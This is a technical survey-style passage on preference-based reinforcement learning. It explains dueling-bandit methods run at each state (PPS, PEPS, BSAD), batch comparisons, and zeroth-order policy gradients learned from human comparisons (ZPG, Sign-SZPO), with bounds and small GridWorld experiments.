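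A contextual or continuous problem doesn't require a linear score. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) considers options that vary continuously, such as the settings of a machine, and measures regret by the Condorcet winner's margin over the options chosen. It assumes that preferences vary smoothly, so a duel at one setting also gives information about nearby settings, as shared features do in the linear case. This works if there are only a few dimensions, but a short list of settings can't describe a language model's responses. The contextual algorithms that allow any table of preferences look for a von Neumann winner instead of a Condorcet winner.

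## Running a duel at every state: from one decision to many

Unlike a choice in a dueling bandit, an action in a task with many steps affects what comes next, so its value depends on what the learner does afterwards. A dueling bandit could solve such a task by treating every policy as one option, but with 20 states and three actions in each, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign an action to every state. It is much more practical to run a separate contest among the three actions in each of the 20 states.

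### Working backwards from the last step

Duels over later decisions have to be settled before duels over earlier ones. Suppose a delivery robot first picks one of two corridors and then one of several doors. If it picks doors at random, the north corridor may lose its duels because most of its doors are wrong, even if one of them is the best door in the building. So the robot should first run duels among the doors in each corridor and fix the winners. Duels at the start then compare "north, followed by its best door" with "south, followed by its best door".

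*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm called Preference-based Policy Search (PPS). PPS starts with the states of the last step and moves back one step at a time. In each state, a dueling-bandit algorithm selects pairs of actions to compare. For each pair, a simulator that can start from any state runs one trajectory per action, following the policy already fixed for later steps until the episode ends. A person then compares the two trajectories. Once the bandit algorithm selects a winning action, PPS fixes that action for the state.

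Reinforcement learning with rewards often works backwards too, but it passes back the reward still to come from each later state. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they don't reveal these amounts. PPS instead passes back a policy, which it has to run again for every duel.

Mistakes at different steps add up. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal one. Let $\mathrm{loss}_h(s)$ be the value lost in state $s$ by taking the learned action instead of the optimal policy's action, if the learned policy finishes the episode in both cases. Then

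$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi^*}\big[\mathrm{loss}_h(s_h)\big]$$

A policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value if its loss in every state is below $\varepsilon/H$. Reaching this precision takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ duels per action, because the number of duels grows with the inverse square of the margin. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, PPS needs on the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, times a logarithm, if preferences between policies satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Xu and colleagues also show that any algorithm needs at least about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. The two bounds differ by a factor of $H^2$, which is 100 in a ten-step task.

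PPS also needs a link between winning duels and having a high value. Assumption 1 of the paper supplies it. Whenever policy $\pi_1$ has a higher value than $\pi_2$ from state $s$,

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\ge\; C_0\,\big(V_{\pi_1}(s) - V_{\pi_2}(s)\big)$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are random trajectories that the two policies produce from $s$, and $C_0$ is a positive constant. In words, the better policy must win more than half its duels, by a margin at least proportional to its advantage. The optimal policy is then the Condorcet winner.

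The bounds omit $C_0$ as a constant factor, but its size can matter a lot. The required precision is $C_0\varepsilon/H$, so the number of comparisons grows as $1/C_0^2$. One of Xu and colleagues' experiments uses a linear link with a slope of 0.01, for which this factor is 10,000.

### PEPS: getting to a state without a simulator

A robot in a real building can't start from any state it likes. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), the second algorithm of Xu and colleagues, has to travel to each state before it can run a duel there:

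1. **Choose a target state** at the current step, and give the learner an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else.
2. **Learn to reach it.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward. The paper's analysis uses one called EULER.
3. **Duel on arrival.** On one visit the learner takes the first proposed action, and on the next visit the second. The fixed policy finishes both episodes, and a person compares what happened after the target state.
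4. **Fix the winner** when the budget for the state runs out, and go on to the next target.

The artificial reward contains no information about what people want and only helps with navigation. PEPS therefore still doesn't estimate the hidden reward.

Some states are so hard to reach that the learner could never run enough duels in them, but PEPS can choose the wrong actions there without losing much value. If no policy reaches a state with probability above $\varepsilon/2S$, even the worst action there lowers the expected value by at most $\varepsilon/2S$, because the total value is at most 1. All such states together lower it by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

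Xu and colleagues analyse two versions. One stops each contest as soon as it reaches a target accuracy. The other keeps running duels until the budget is spent, so states that are easy to reach get more precise answers. Without logarithms, the bounds are:

| | Stops at a target accuracy | Uses the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Steps in the environment, main term | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
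| Steps in the environment, extra term | $S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ | $S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ |

Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between steps and comparisons, based on the main terms, but the trade-off almost disappears for a small task. With 20 states, five steps, three actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, using the whole budget cuts the main term from 150 million steps to 3 million, but the extra term is 600 million in both cases. The second version saves about a fifth of the steps and needs four times as many comparisons. The saving in steps becomes large only when $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/S$.

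In practice PEPS needed far less data. Xu and colleagues tested it on a four-by-four grid and on random tasks with 20 states and five steps, using only two to eight episodes per state. On the grid, PEPS almost always found the best policy when comparisons were nearly noiseless, but when they were very noisy it did no better than two earlier algorithms, DPS and EPMC. On the random tasks it beat both by more than two standard deviations. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Xu and colleagues tuned PEPS but ran the other two with default settings. They also replaced EULER with the simpler Q-learning.

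### When luck decides the duel

Assumption 1 can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake, because a policy can produce different trajectories each time it runs and a duel compares only one from each side. In an example from Zhang, Wei and Ying, one action yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while the other always yields 1. The first action is better on average, with an expected reward of 1.81, but it wins only 10% of its duels. A dueling bandit would therefore confidently choose the second.

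A noisier judge would get this example right. Suppose people choose between single trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these rewards as scores. The gamble wins almost every time it pays 10, and still wins 47.5% of the time when it pays 0.9, because 0.9 is so close to 1. Overall, it wins about 53% of its duels. Noise helps here because win rates partly reflect the size of the difference in reward, whereas a perfect judge treats a deficit of 0.1 and a lead of 9 as equally decisive. Noise isn't a reliable fix, though, because if the same judge were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, the gamble would win only 34% of the time.

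Xu and colleagues identify two cases in which Assumption 1 holds. In the first, comparisons between single trajectories follow a linear link, so margins are proportional to differences in reward. Averaging over random outcomes then gives a margin proportional to the difference in value. In the second, the environment is deterministic and the judge picks the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. Each policy then produces only one trajectory, so the duel doesn't depend on which trajectories happen to be sampled.

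Random outcomes can also produce cycles. Xu and colleagues' Proposition 1 uses three policies and a perfect judge:

| Policy | Reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| B | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |

B beats A 80% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 52% of the time. Policies can therefore form a cycle even though hidden scores rule out cycles among trajectories. Choosing the Borda winner would not help either. That is B, which wins 60% of its duels on average, against 54% for C and 36% for A, but has by far the lowest average reward.

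This problem was known before PEPS. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) uses the name *probabilistic dominance* for the rule that one policy is better than another if its trajectories win more often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, credits Fürnkranz and colleagues with a 2012 algorithm that improves a policy by this rule, and notes that cycles can leave the best policy undefined. One remedy is to assume that cycles don't occur, as in Assumption 1, and another is to look for a von Neumann winner among random mixtures of policies. Xu and colleagues don't pursue the second approach because it usually involves an exponential number of policies.

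The policy with the highest average may not be the right answer. Someone who will run the robot once may prefer the action that wins nine times in ten, while someone who will run it a thousand times cares about the total. Single comparisons by a perfect judge can't determine which policy is right, because they show only the order of the outcomes.

Fitting a reward model doesn't remove the difficulty. Knox and colleagues changed their delivery game so that entering certain cells led to a good or a bad payoff with equal probability, and simulated 3,000 comparisons per task. When the simulated judges compared total rewards, the learned reward functions did not always lead to near-optimal policies. In one setting, with a good payoff of 1,000, the method failed on all ten tasks. When the judges compared regret, which a lucky outcome doesn't reduce for a bad gamble, the method succeeded in every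 setting.

### Comparing batches

Zhang, Wei and Ying address this by showing the judge a batch of $M$ trajectories from each action, instead of one, and asking which batch has the higher average reward. As $M$ grows, luck has less effect on the averages. In the example, for any batch size up to 90, a batch from the gamble wins if it contains at least one payoff of 10. Its chance of winning is therefore $1 - 0.9^M$, which first exceeds one half at $M = 7$.

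Their Lemma 1 proves that large enough batches always work. If rewards lie between 0 and $D$, and the best action leads every other action by at least $\Delta_{\min}$ in value, the best action is the Condorcet winner in every state once

$$M \ge \frac{8D^2}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

The proof uses a standard bound on how far the average of $M$ trajectories can be from its expected value. For the gamble, the formula gives a batch size of 1,220, although seven would be enough. Part of the excess comes from the last step of the proof, which requires the best action to win more than 98% of its duels instead of just over half.

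A batch of seven is sufficient but inefficient, because a win rate of 52% takes many duels to detect. If $\bar\Delta$ is the better action's margin above one half in a batch duel, the number of episodes needed is roughly proportional to $M/\bar\Delta^2$:

| Batch size $M$ | Chance that the better action wins | $M/\bar\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | the wrong action wins |
| 4 | 34% | the wrong action wins |
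| 7 | 52% | 14,900 |
| 10 | 65% | 440 |
| 24 | 92% | 136 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 400 |
| 1,220 | almost 100% | 4,880 |

The best batch size for this problem is about 24. Beyond that, the judge is already right almost every time, so bigger batches only use up episodes. The designer can't work out this number in advance, since it depends on the hidden rewards.

### BSAD, step by step

BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling) uses batch comparisons in the backward construction. It chooses actions with a modified version of RUCB, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section.

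In each state of the current step, BSAD picks a candidate and a challenger much as RUCB does, but without the preference for a favourite. It never pairs an action with itself, because the aim is to identify the best policy and poor choices during learning carry no penalty. The learner takes the candidate on $M$ visits to the state and the challenger on the next $M$, and the fixed policy finishes each episode. The judge then compares the two batches of episodes.

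The stopping rule pessimistically subtracts the uncertainty bonus from each observed win rate. The contest in a state ends when some action's reduced win rate is at least one half against every other action. Once this has happened in every state of the current step, BSAD fixes the winners and moves one step earlier.

BSAD also uses an artificial reward to reach the states, but it doesn't target one state at a time. The reward for arriving in a state is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. A form of Q-learning maximises this reward, which sends the learner towards states it has seldom visited, so the contests in all the states of a step advance together. This exploration doesn't require a model of how the environment moves between states. BSAD stores on the order of $SA^2$ numbers, compared with $S^2A^2$ for PEPS as Xu and colleagues analyse it.

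Theorem 1 bounds the number of episodes. With probability at least $1 - O(\delta)$, BSAD returns the optimal policy within

$$K = \tilde{O}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{S A^3 h^2 M \log(1/\delta)}{\min_{s,a}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big[\bar\Delta_h^M(s,a)\; p_h^{\pi}(s)\big]^2}\right)$$

episodes. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and some logarithms, $\bar\Delta_h^M(s,a)$ is the margin by which the best action wins a batch duel against action $a$, and $p_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$. The bound adapts to the task, and lopsided duels make it smaller.

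BSAD's bound also becomes very large if any state is hard to reach. BSAD guarantees exactly the right action in every state, so, unlike PEPS, it can't ignore rare states. A state that no policy reaches more than 1% of the time can multiply the bound by 10,000, even if nothing important happens there.

Zhang, Wei and Ying compare BSAD with earlier algorithms. Here $\bar\Delta$ and $\Delta_{\min}$ are the smallest margins in win probability and in value, and $p$ is the highest probability of reaching the hardest state:

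| Algorithm | Feedback | Bound, without most logarithms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | rewards | $H^3SA/(\Delta_{\min}^2\, p)$ | optimal policy |
| Q-learning | rewards | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
| P2R with Q-learning | comparisons, turned into rewards | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
| PEPS | comparisons | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ | within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
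| BSAD | batch comparisons | $H^3SA^3M/(\bar\Delta\, p)^2$ | optimal policy |

P2R is the reduction by Wang and colleagues that converts comparisons into approximate reward labels. The rows use different units, since Xu and colleagues count steps and the bound for BSAD counts episodes. (The PEPS row includes a factor of $A$ in its second term that the published comparison leaves out.)

From these bounds Zhang, Wei and Ying conclude that learning from comparisons is "almost no harder" than learning from rewards, apart from polynomial factors in the numbers of actions and steps, which can be large. With the batch size that Lemma 1 requires, BSAD's bound exceeds MOCA's by a factor of about $A^2/p$, ignoring the scale of the rewards. For ten actions and a state that the learner can reach 10% of the time, that factor is 1,000. Both are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

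### What the experiment tested

Zhang, Wei and Ying ran BSAD on a task based on the gamble, with a top prize of 10 and two copies of the starting state. With batches of two and four, BSAD converged to the wrong policy, as expected from the table of win rates. With larger batches it found the right one, and the number of episodes it needed fell and then rose as the batch size increased.

BSAD learned almost as well as Q-learning, which saw the true rewards, and better than the other methods that learned from comparisons. It also ran much faster than the methods that infer rewards:

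| Algorithm | Running time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| BSAD | 171 |
| PEPS, adapted to batches | 179 |
| Q-learning with true rewards | 1,090 |
| REGIME, which fits a reward model | 4,614 |
| P2R with Q-learning | 5,898 |

Zhang, Wei and Ying attribute BSAD's speed to the difficulty of training reward models. That can't be the whole explanation, because BSAD was also six times as fast as Q-learning with true rewards, which has no reward model to train. The times also leave out the main burden of using comparisons, which is getting people to make them, because a computer gave all the answers.

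BSAD's experiment is too small to support claims about reinforcement learning in general. Each starting state offers two actions and the states that follow offer only one, so the learner makes a single decision per episode. The task therefore never tests the backward construction, in which an error at a late step could distort the duels at earlier ones. The grid and random tasks in the PEPS paper are also small, but they involve a sequence of decisions. BSAD's experiment does show that the batch size can determine which policy wins, and that the designer gets no warning if it is too small. With batches of four, the stopping rule's confidence in the wrong action grows as data accumulate.

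### Does BSAD need a reward?

BSAD never estimates a reward, and in that sense the phrase "without reward inference" in its title is accurate. But its judge, who compares average rewards without error, needs scores with meaningful distances between them. To compare 24 trajectories worth 1 each with two worth 10 each and 22 worth 0.9 each, the judge has to know that the two big successes outweigh the 22 small shortfalls, not just which outcomes are better.

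Single comparisons by a perfect judge can't supply this information. If the top prize were 1.05 instead of 10, the gamble would be worth only 0.915 on average. With large batches, the batch judge would then usually choose the other action, but a judge of single trajectories would give the same answers as before. BSAD requires the person to work out the distances between outcomes before answering, while in standard RLHF a program infers them from many simple choices.

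It is uncertain whether people can do this, and the experiment used no human judges. Zhang, Wei and Ying argue that an evaluator can look at several responses from each of two policies and say which is better on average, or watch several drone flights and compare success rates. That seems plausible if every flight either succeeds or fails, but less so if a few outcomes matter far more than the rest. A person might instead match up the trajectories and count which batch wins more often. Larger batches would then make the error worse, because the gamble would almost never win a majority of 24 matches.

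Some noise would do less damage. Zhang, Wei and Ying say their analysis extends to other link functions if $\bar\Delta$ is redefined. If the judge compares batch averages through a logistic curve, the gamble's win rate approaches 69% instead of 100% as the batches grow. The learner needs more duels but still finds the right action.

BSAD relaxes the common assumption that a trajectory's score is a sum over steps, so the judge may score the trajectory as a whole. But the analysis assumes that one policy is best from every state at every step, which can fail if the score depends on something the state doesn't record. Suppose a tour guide scores well for ending at the museum, unless the tour has already been there. If the state is only the current street corner, the best last action depends on the earlier route, so a duel at the last step has no single right answer. The designer can add the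 route to the state, but the number of states then grows quickly.

Zhang, Wei and Ying also say that their results don't require a Condorcet winner, which is true only of single comparisons. Theorem 1 assumes that $M$ is large enough to make the optimal action the Condorcet winner in every batch duel. Choosing such an $M$ with confidence requires some idea of $D$ and $\Delta_{\min}$, which depend on the hidden reward.

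### Later work and larger state spaces

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, keep the duel at every state but assume neither a hidden reward nor a Condorcet winner. In their example, a website shows a user two items and records which one the user clicks. The pair shown affects what the user does next, and so the next state. Preferences may change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm is designed to choose items with a high total Borda score over the steps of an episode.

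To estimate the scores, the algorithm sometimes shows a uniformly random pair. If there are $K$ items, it in effect credits the first item with $K$ points if it wins and every other item with zero. An item comes up first once in $K$ times, so its average credit equals its Borda score. One random comparison thus gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate for all the items. Regret grows as

$$(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

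over $T$ episodes, up to logarithms, and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If the pair didn't affect the next state, the bound would be smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, which is 2 in an eight-step task. The extra regret arises because a comparison that reveals the best item may also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode.

Judging is much easier here than in BSAD, because the user only chooses between two visible items. But comparisons within a state can't show that one state is better than another. In any state, the items' Borda scores average exactly one half, however good or bad the items are. Suppose one page offers ten equally excellent items and another offers one passable item and nine terrible ones. Each excellent item scores 0.5, while the passable one scores 0.95, counting its comparison with itself as a tie. An algorithm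 that maximises total Borda score would therefore steer users towards the second page. PEPS and BSAD avoid this problem because their duels compare the consequences of actions, including the states they lead to.

All three algorithms need a separate contest in every state, and Tsuchiya and colleagues also test theirs only on small instances. Running a contest in every state is infeasible for a language model that treats each token as an action, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, each a different state. Text otherwise suits the backward construction well. The learner can restart from any partial response, so it has the simulator that PPS requires. Adding a token always has the same result, so if the policy picks one fixed token in each state, chance plays no part and single comparisons are enough.

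Methods for larger problems avoid this problem by sharing information between states, usually through a reward function. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows very flexible rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. Its algorithm chooses opponents so that duels stay informative even when one option is already known to be much better than another. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) also learns a reward from a broad class of functions. Both papers study one-step problems. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) likewise treats a whole response as a single action and learns a reward model as it collects comparisons. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers tasks with many steps, but it also fits a reward model under a Bradley-Terry assumption.

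Zhang and Ying's ZPG takes the opposite route. It still fits no reward model, and gives up the separate contest in every state.

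## Following the policy gradient from comparisons

A policy for a large task is usually a neural network whose behavior is determined by a list of numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Changing the parameters changes the policy in every state at once, so the learner doesn't need to list the states. The *policy gradient*, $\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)$, is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the policy's value fastest. Standard methods calculate it from rewards, but a learner without rewards can look for it by changing the parameters slightly and asking people whether the new policy does better than the old one.

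### Perturb, compare, step

Yue and Joachims used this idea in their 2009 work on search engines. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, keeps one set of parameters. For each query, it picks a random direction, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction, and runs a duel between the shifted and current versions. If the shifted version wins, the algorithm moves the current parameters a step in that direction; otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

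A parameter change that improves the results wins only slightly more than half its duels, so one duel is weak evidence, but over many rounds the parameters gradually move toward better results. In simulations with 50 parameters, the algorithm did about as well as a similar method that was given the exact win probability for each pair instead of one win or loss.

The update uses neither scores nor a link function, but the proof that it works assumes both. Yue and Joachims suppose a hidden utility that is strictly concave in the parameters, so it has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck. Regret then grows at most as $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$ for $d$ parameters. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* describes two later variants that reduce the noise by testing several directions before each step. One tries two opposite shifts, and the other shifts each parameter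 separately and combines the shifts that won.

When a policy is a neural network, its value as a function of the network's parameters doesn't have a single peak, and in a task with many steps the outcome of a duel also depends on luck. Zhang and Ying designed ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient) for these conditions. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates a gradient from differences in value, without calculating a derivative.

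### ZPG line by line

Each update of ZPG has seven steps:

1. Draw a random direction $v_t$, a vector of length 1 with one entry per parameter.
2. Make a perturbed policy with parameters $\theta_t + \mu v_t$, where $\mu$ is the perturbation distance.
3. Run the current and the perturbed policy $N$ times each, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories.
4. Show each pair to $M$ judges and record the share $p_{t,n}$ who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory.
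5. Trim the share so that it lies between $\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$, for a small constant $\Delta$.
6. Convert each share into a difference in reward with the inverse of the link function, $\sigma^{-1}$, average over the pairs, and estimate the gradient as
$$\hat g_t = \frac{d}{\mu}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_{t,n})\right] v_t$$
7. Move the parameters to $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \hat g_t$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

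For the logistic link, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the log-odds of $p$. If 73% of judges prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory, its estimated reward is about 1 higher than the other trajectory's. A unanimous vote would make the estimated difference infinite, so $p$ is trimmed to lie between $\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$. The experiments use $\Delta = 0.001$, which limits the difference to 6.9 in either direction.

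The factor $d/\mu$ corrects for testing only one direction at a time. Suppose a policy has two parameters and its true gradient is (3, 4). A shift of $\mu$ along the first parameter changes the value by about $3\mu$, and multiplying by $d/\mu = 2/\mu$ gives an estimate of about (6, 0). A shift along the second parameter gives about (0, 8). The average of the two estimates is about (3, 4). If the shift goes the opposite way, the value falls and the estimated difference is negative, so the step is still in the direction that increases the value.

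Step 6 converts each pair's share before averaging, and this order protects ZPG from the problem of lucky trajectories. Take the gamble from the previous section, which pays 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, against a certain 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, almost every judge prefers it when it pays 10, and 47.5% do when it pays 0.9. The inverse link turns these shares into a lead of 9 and a deficit of 0.1, which average to 0.81, the true difference in value. If ZPG pooled all the votes first, it would find a win rate of 52.8% and a difference of only 0.11. (Trimming at 0.001 would cut the lead of 9 to 6.9 and the average to 0.60.)

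ZPG needs a panel of judges because a single judge's answer is only a win or a loss, which doesn't show how far one trajectory leads the other. The formula also treats disagreement between judges as evidence that two trajectories are nearly equal. If 73% of a panel love a trajectory and 27% hate it, ZPG still records a lead of one point.

The block-coordinate version, ZBCPG, changes only the choice of direction. It picks $K$ parameters at random, moves each up or down by the same amount, and leaves the rest unchanged. The designer can therefore perturb one layer of a network at a time, or have several machines test different blocks in parallel.

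### What the convergence bound says

Zhang and Ying prove the same bound for both versions. Take a policy $\theta_R$ at random from those the algorithm passed through in $T$ updates. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta V(\pi_{\theta_R})\|^2\big] \le C\left(d\,\frac{H}{T} + d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + H\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N}}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The first term is the error from stopping after a limited number of updates.

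The second comes from having a limited number of judges. The inverse link is curved, so random errors in the shares don't cancel out. If 90% of all possible judges would prefer a trajectory, its true lead is 2.20 points, but estimates from panels of 100 judges average about 0.05 points too high. Larger panels reduce this bias, but running more pairs doesn't.

The third term is due to luck in the trajectories and shrinks with the number of pairs.

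In ordinary zeroth-order optimisation, a smaller perturbation gives a better estimate because the function is closer to linear over a short distance. ZPG can't make $\mu$ very small because it divides the estimated value difference by $\mu$, which magnifies any error. With 100 parameters, an error of 0.01 in the value difference becomes an error of 10 in the gradient estimate when $\mu = 0.1$, and of 100 when $\mu = 0.01$. The theorem therefore sets $\mu^2$ to the larger of $1/\sqrt M$ and $H/\sqrt{dN}$, up to constants, so the perturbation can shrink only as both the panel and the number of pairs grow.

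A small gradient means that the policy is near a *stationary point*, where small changes to the parameters barely affect performance. This could be the best policy, a lesser peak or a plateau. Suppose a policy chooses between actions worth 0 and 1, and picks the better one with probability $p = e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$. The gradient of its expected reward is $p(1-p)$. If the policy picks the better action one time in a thousand, the gradient is about 0.001, so the policy meets the guarantee of a small gradient even though it is almost the worst possible. BSAD's theorem guarantees the optimal policy, but only for tasks small enough to list every state. Zhang and Ying expect ZPG to reach the best policy if the value function meets extra conditions, such as having a single peak, but concede that these conditions are often doubtful in practice. They also note that ZPG has no strategy for exploring,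 so it may never find behaviour that is hard to reach.

Bringing the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ takes at most on the order of $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$ judgements, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of parameters, $d$, multiplies this bound by 256. The bound is for the worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer judgements.

### The GridWorld test

Zhang and Ying tested both versions on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. About half the squares carry a reward, which is drawn from a normal distribution and is therefore often negative. The agent starts in the middle and makes 20 moves, but each move has a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy has one parameter for each of the four moves in each square, 100 in all. Simulated judges compared trajectories using the Bradley-Terry model in one experiment and a *Weibull* link, which isn't symmetric, in two others. Under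 this link, a trajectory that leads by one point wins 71% or 75% of the time, depending on whether it comes first or second.

| Average return of the final policy | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
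| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

The margin of error, about 0.09 either way, reflects repeated evaluations of the policies, not repeated training. Training seems to add more variation, since ZBCPG scored 0.26 higher with 100 judges than with 1,000, though fewer judges should make its estimates worse. That difference is larger than ZPG's lead of 0.14 over PPO under Bradley-Terry. Both versions of ZPG beat PPO in all three columns of the table, so the small advantage may be real.

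It also isn't clear that the reward model caused PPO's lower return, which Zhang and Ying attribute partly to the model's inaccuracy. The model was only a table of rewards for a small grid, and 1,000 judges had compared each of the 500,000 pairs in its training data, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. PPO also had a KL penalty, which ZPG did not, and the penalty may have limited how much PPO's policy improved.

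DPO's very low return needs a similar qualification. Zhang and Ying attribute it both to DPO's formula, which is valid only when actions have predictable results, and to DPO staying close to a poor reference policy. The online version uses the same formula and differs only in taking the current policy as the reference. It reached 1.71, so the fixed reference must account for most of the shortfall.

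In the Weibull experiments, ZPG used the correct link function, while the other methods assumed Bradley-Terry. The mismatch hurt PPO and online DPO only slightly, so the two link functions are probably too similar for this to be a severe test.

ZPG's main drawback is the number of judgements it needs. With 1,000 pairs and 1,000 judges per pair, each update takes a million judgements, and the full run of 1,000 updates takes a billion. At ten seconds each, people would need about 2.8 million hours to train a policy with 100 parameters. The baselines used the same number in this experiment to keep the comparison fair, but may not have needed that many. Even a billion judgements are too few to make the theorem's bound useful. With $C$ set to 1, the three terms of the bound are about 2, 830 and 630, but the squared gradient of a value function that smooth, with values between 0 and 20, can't exceed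 40 anywhere.

Splitting the panel saves time but doesn't reduce the total work of judging. When Zhang and Ying divided the parameters into five blocks and gave each block its own 200 judges, ZBCPG learned faster but converged to a worse policy, which is consistent with the second error term. They suggest replacing people with AI judges or reusing judgements from earlier updates.

### When the link function is wrong

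If the assumed link has the right shape but the wrong steepness, ZPG multiplies every difference by the same constant, which only changes the size of its steps. A link of the wrong shape can reverse the direction of the steps.

Suppose the perturbed policy does 9 points better in 10% of pairs and 1.1 points worse in the rest, making it 0.09 points worse on average. The judges follow a linear link and choose it 95% of the time in the first case and 44.5% in the second. A designer who assumes a logistic link converts these shares into a lead of 2.94 and a deficit of 0.22. Their weighted average is a lead of about 0.10, so ZPG steps towards the worse policy. Using more judges or pairs would not correct this error.

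*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes the need to know the link function by estimating only which of two policies is better, not by how much. It draws a random direction $v_t$, perturbs the current policy's parameters along it, runs both the current and perturbed policies, and takes a majority vote on which is better. If the perturbed policy wins, the parameters move along $v_t$, and if it loses, they move the same distance in the opposite direction.

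Knowing which policy won the vote is enough to estimate the gradient's direction, because a small shift improves the policy exactly when it points partly along the gradient. Flipping the losing directions makes them all point uphill, and their sideways parts cancel on average. For the gradient (3, 4) in the earlier example, the average step before multiplying by the learning rate is (0.48, 0.64). This step points in the right direction, but it would be the same length if the gradient were (30, 40). Since the steps don't get shorter near a peak, the learning rate has to fall during training.

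### What Sign-SZPO assumes instead

Sign-SZPO still assumes that every trajectory has a hidden reward. The link can be any strictly increasing, smooth and symmetric function with a positive slope where two options are equal. Zhang and Ying say they impose symmetry for simplicity, and the Weibull link from their GridWorld test does not satisfy it.

The more demanding assumption is that the judge compares two batches of $D$ trajectories by their average rewards, much as in BSAD. The batches are needed because a majority vote on single trajectories can favour the worse policy. Zhang and Ying give an example in which one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability $\varepsilon$; otherwise, it earns 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The second policy is better because its average reward is $1+\varepsilon$, but a judge who always picks the higher reward favours it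 in most comparisons only if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.375. For a Bradley-Terry judge the threshold is 0.277, and a judge with a linear link favours the second policy for any positive $\varepsilon$.

They call this limit *distinguishability*, written $\varepsilon^*_D$. Roughly, it is the gap in value above which the judges' votes are sure to favour the better of any two policies by a reasonable margin. It enters the bound directly:

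$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta V(\pi_{\theta_R})\|\big] = \sqrt d\cdot\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac HT} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon^*_D}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs of batches, and $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the link function at a tie. The last term doesn't shrink with more updates or votes. Only larger batches are sure to reduce it, and they do so slowly. Since $\varepsilon^*_D$ is at most about $H/\sqrt D$, halving the term can take batches 16 times as large. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average large batches accurately.

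More decisive judges, represented by a steeper link, make each vote more reliable when the averages are close, which reduces the second term. But they also make small and large leads count more equally, which can increase the third. Taking a majority vote among several judges on each pair has the same two effects, so in the example it would move the threshold from 0.277 towards 0.375.

### How this fits the impossibility result

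Sign-SZPO is consistent with the proof by Wang and colleagues that an unknown link can leave the best policy undetermined, and the earlier example with three outcomes shows why. The middle outcome could be worth 0.55 or 0.67, depending on the link, so a gamble between top and bottom worth 0.6 was better than middle in the first case and worse in the second.

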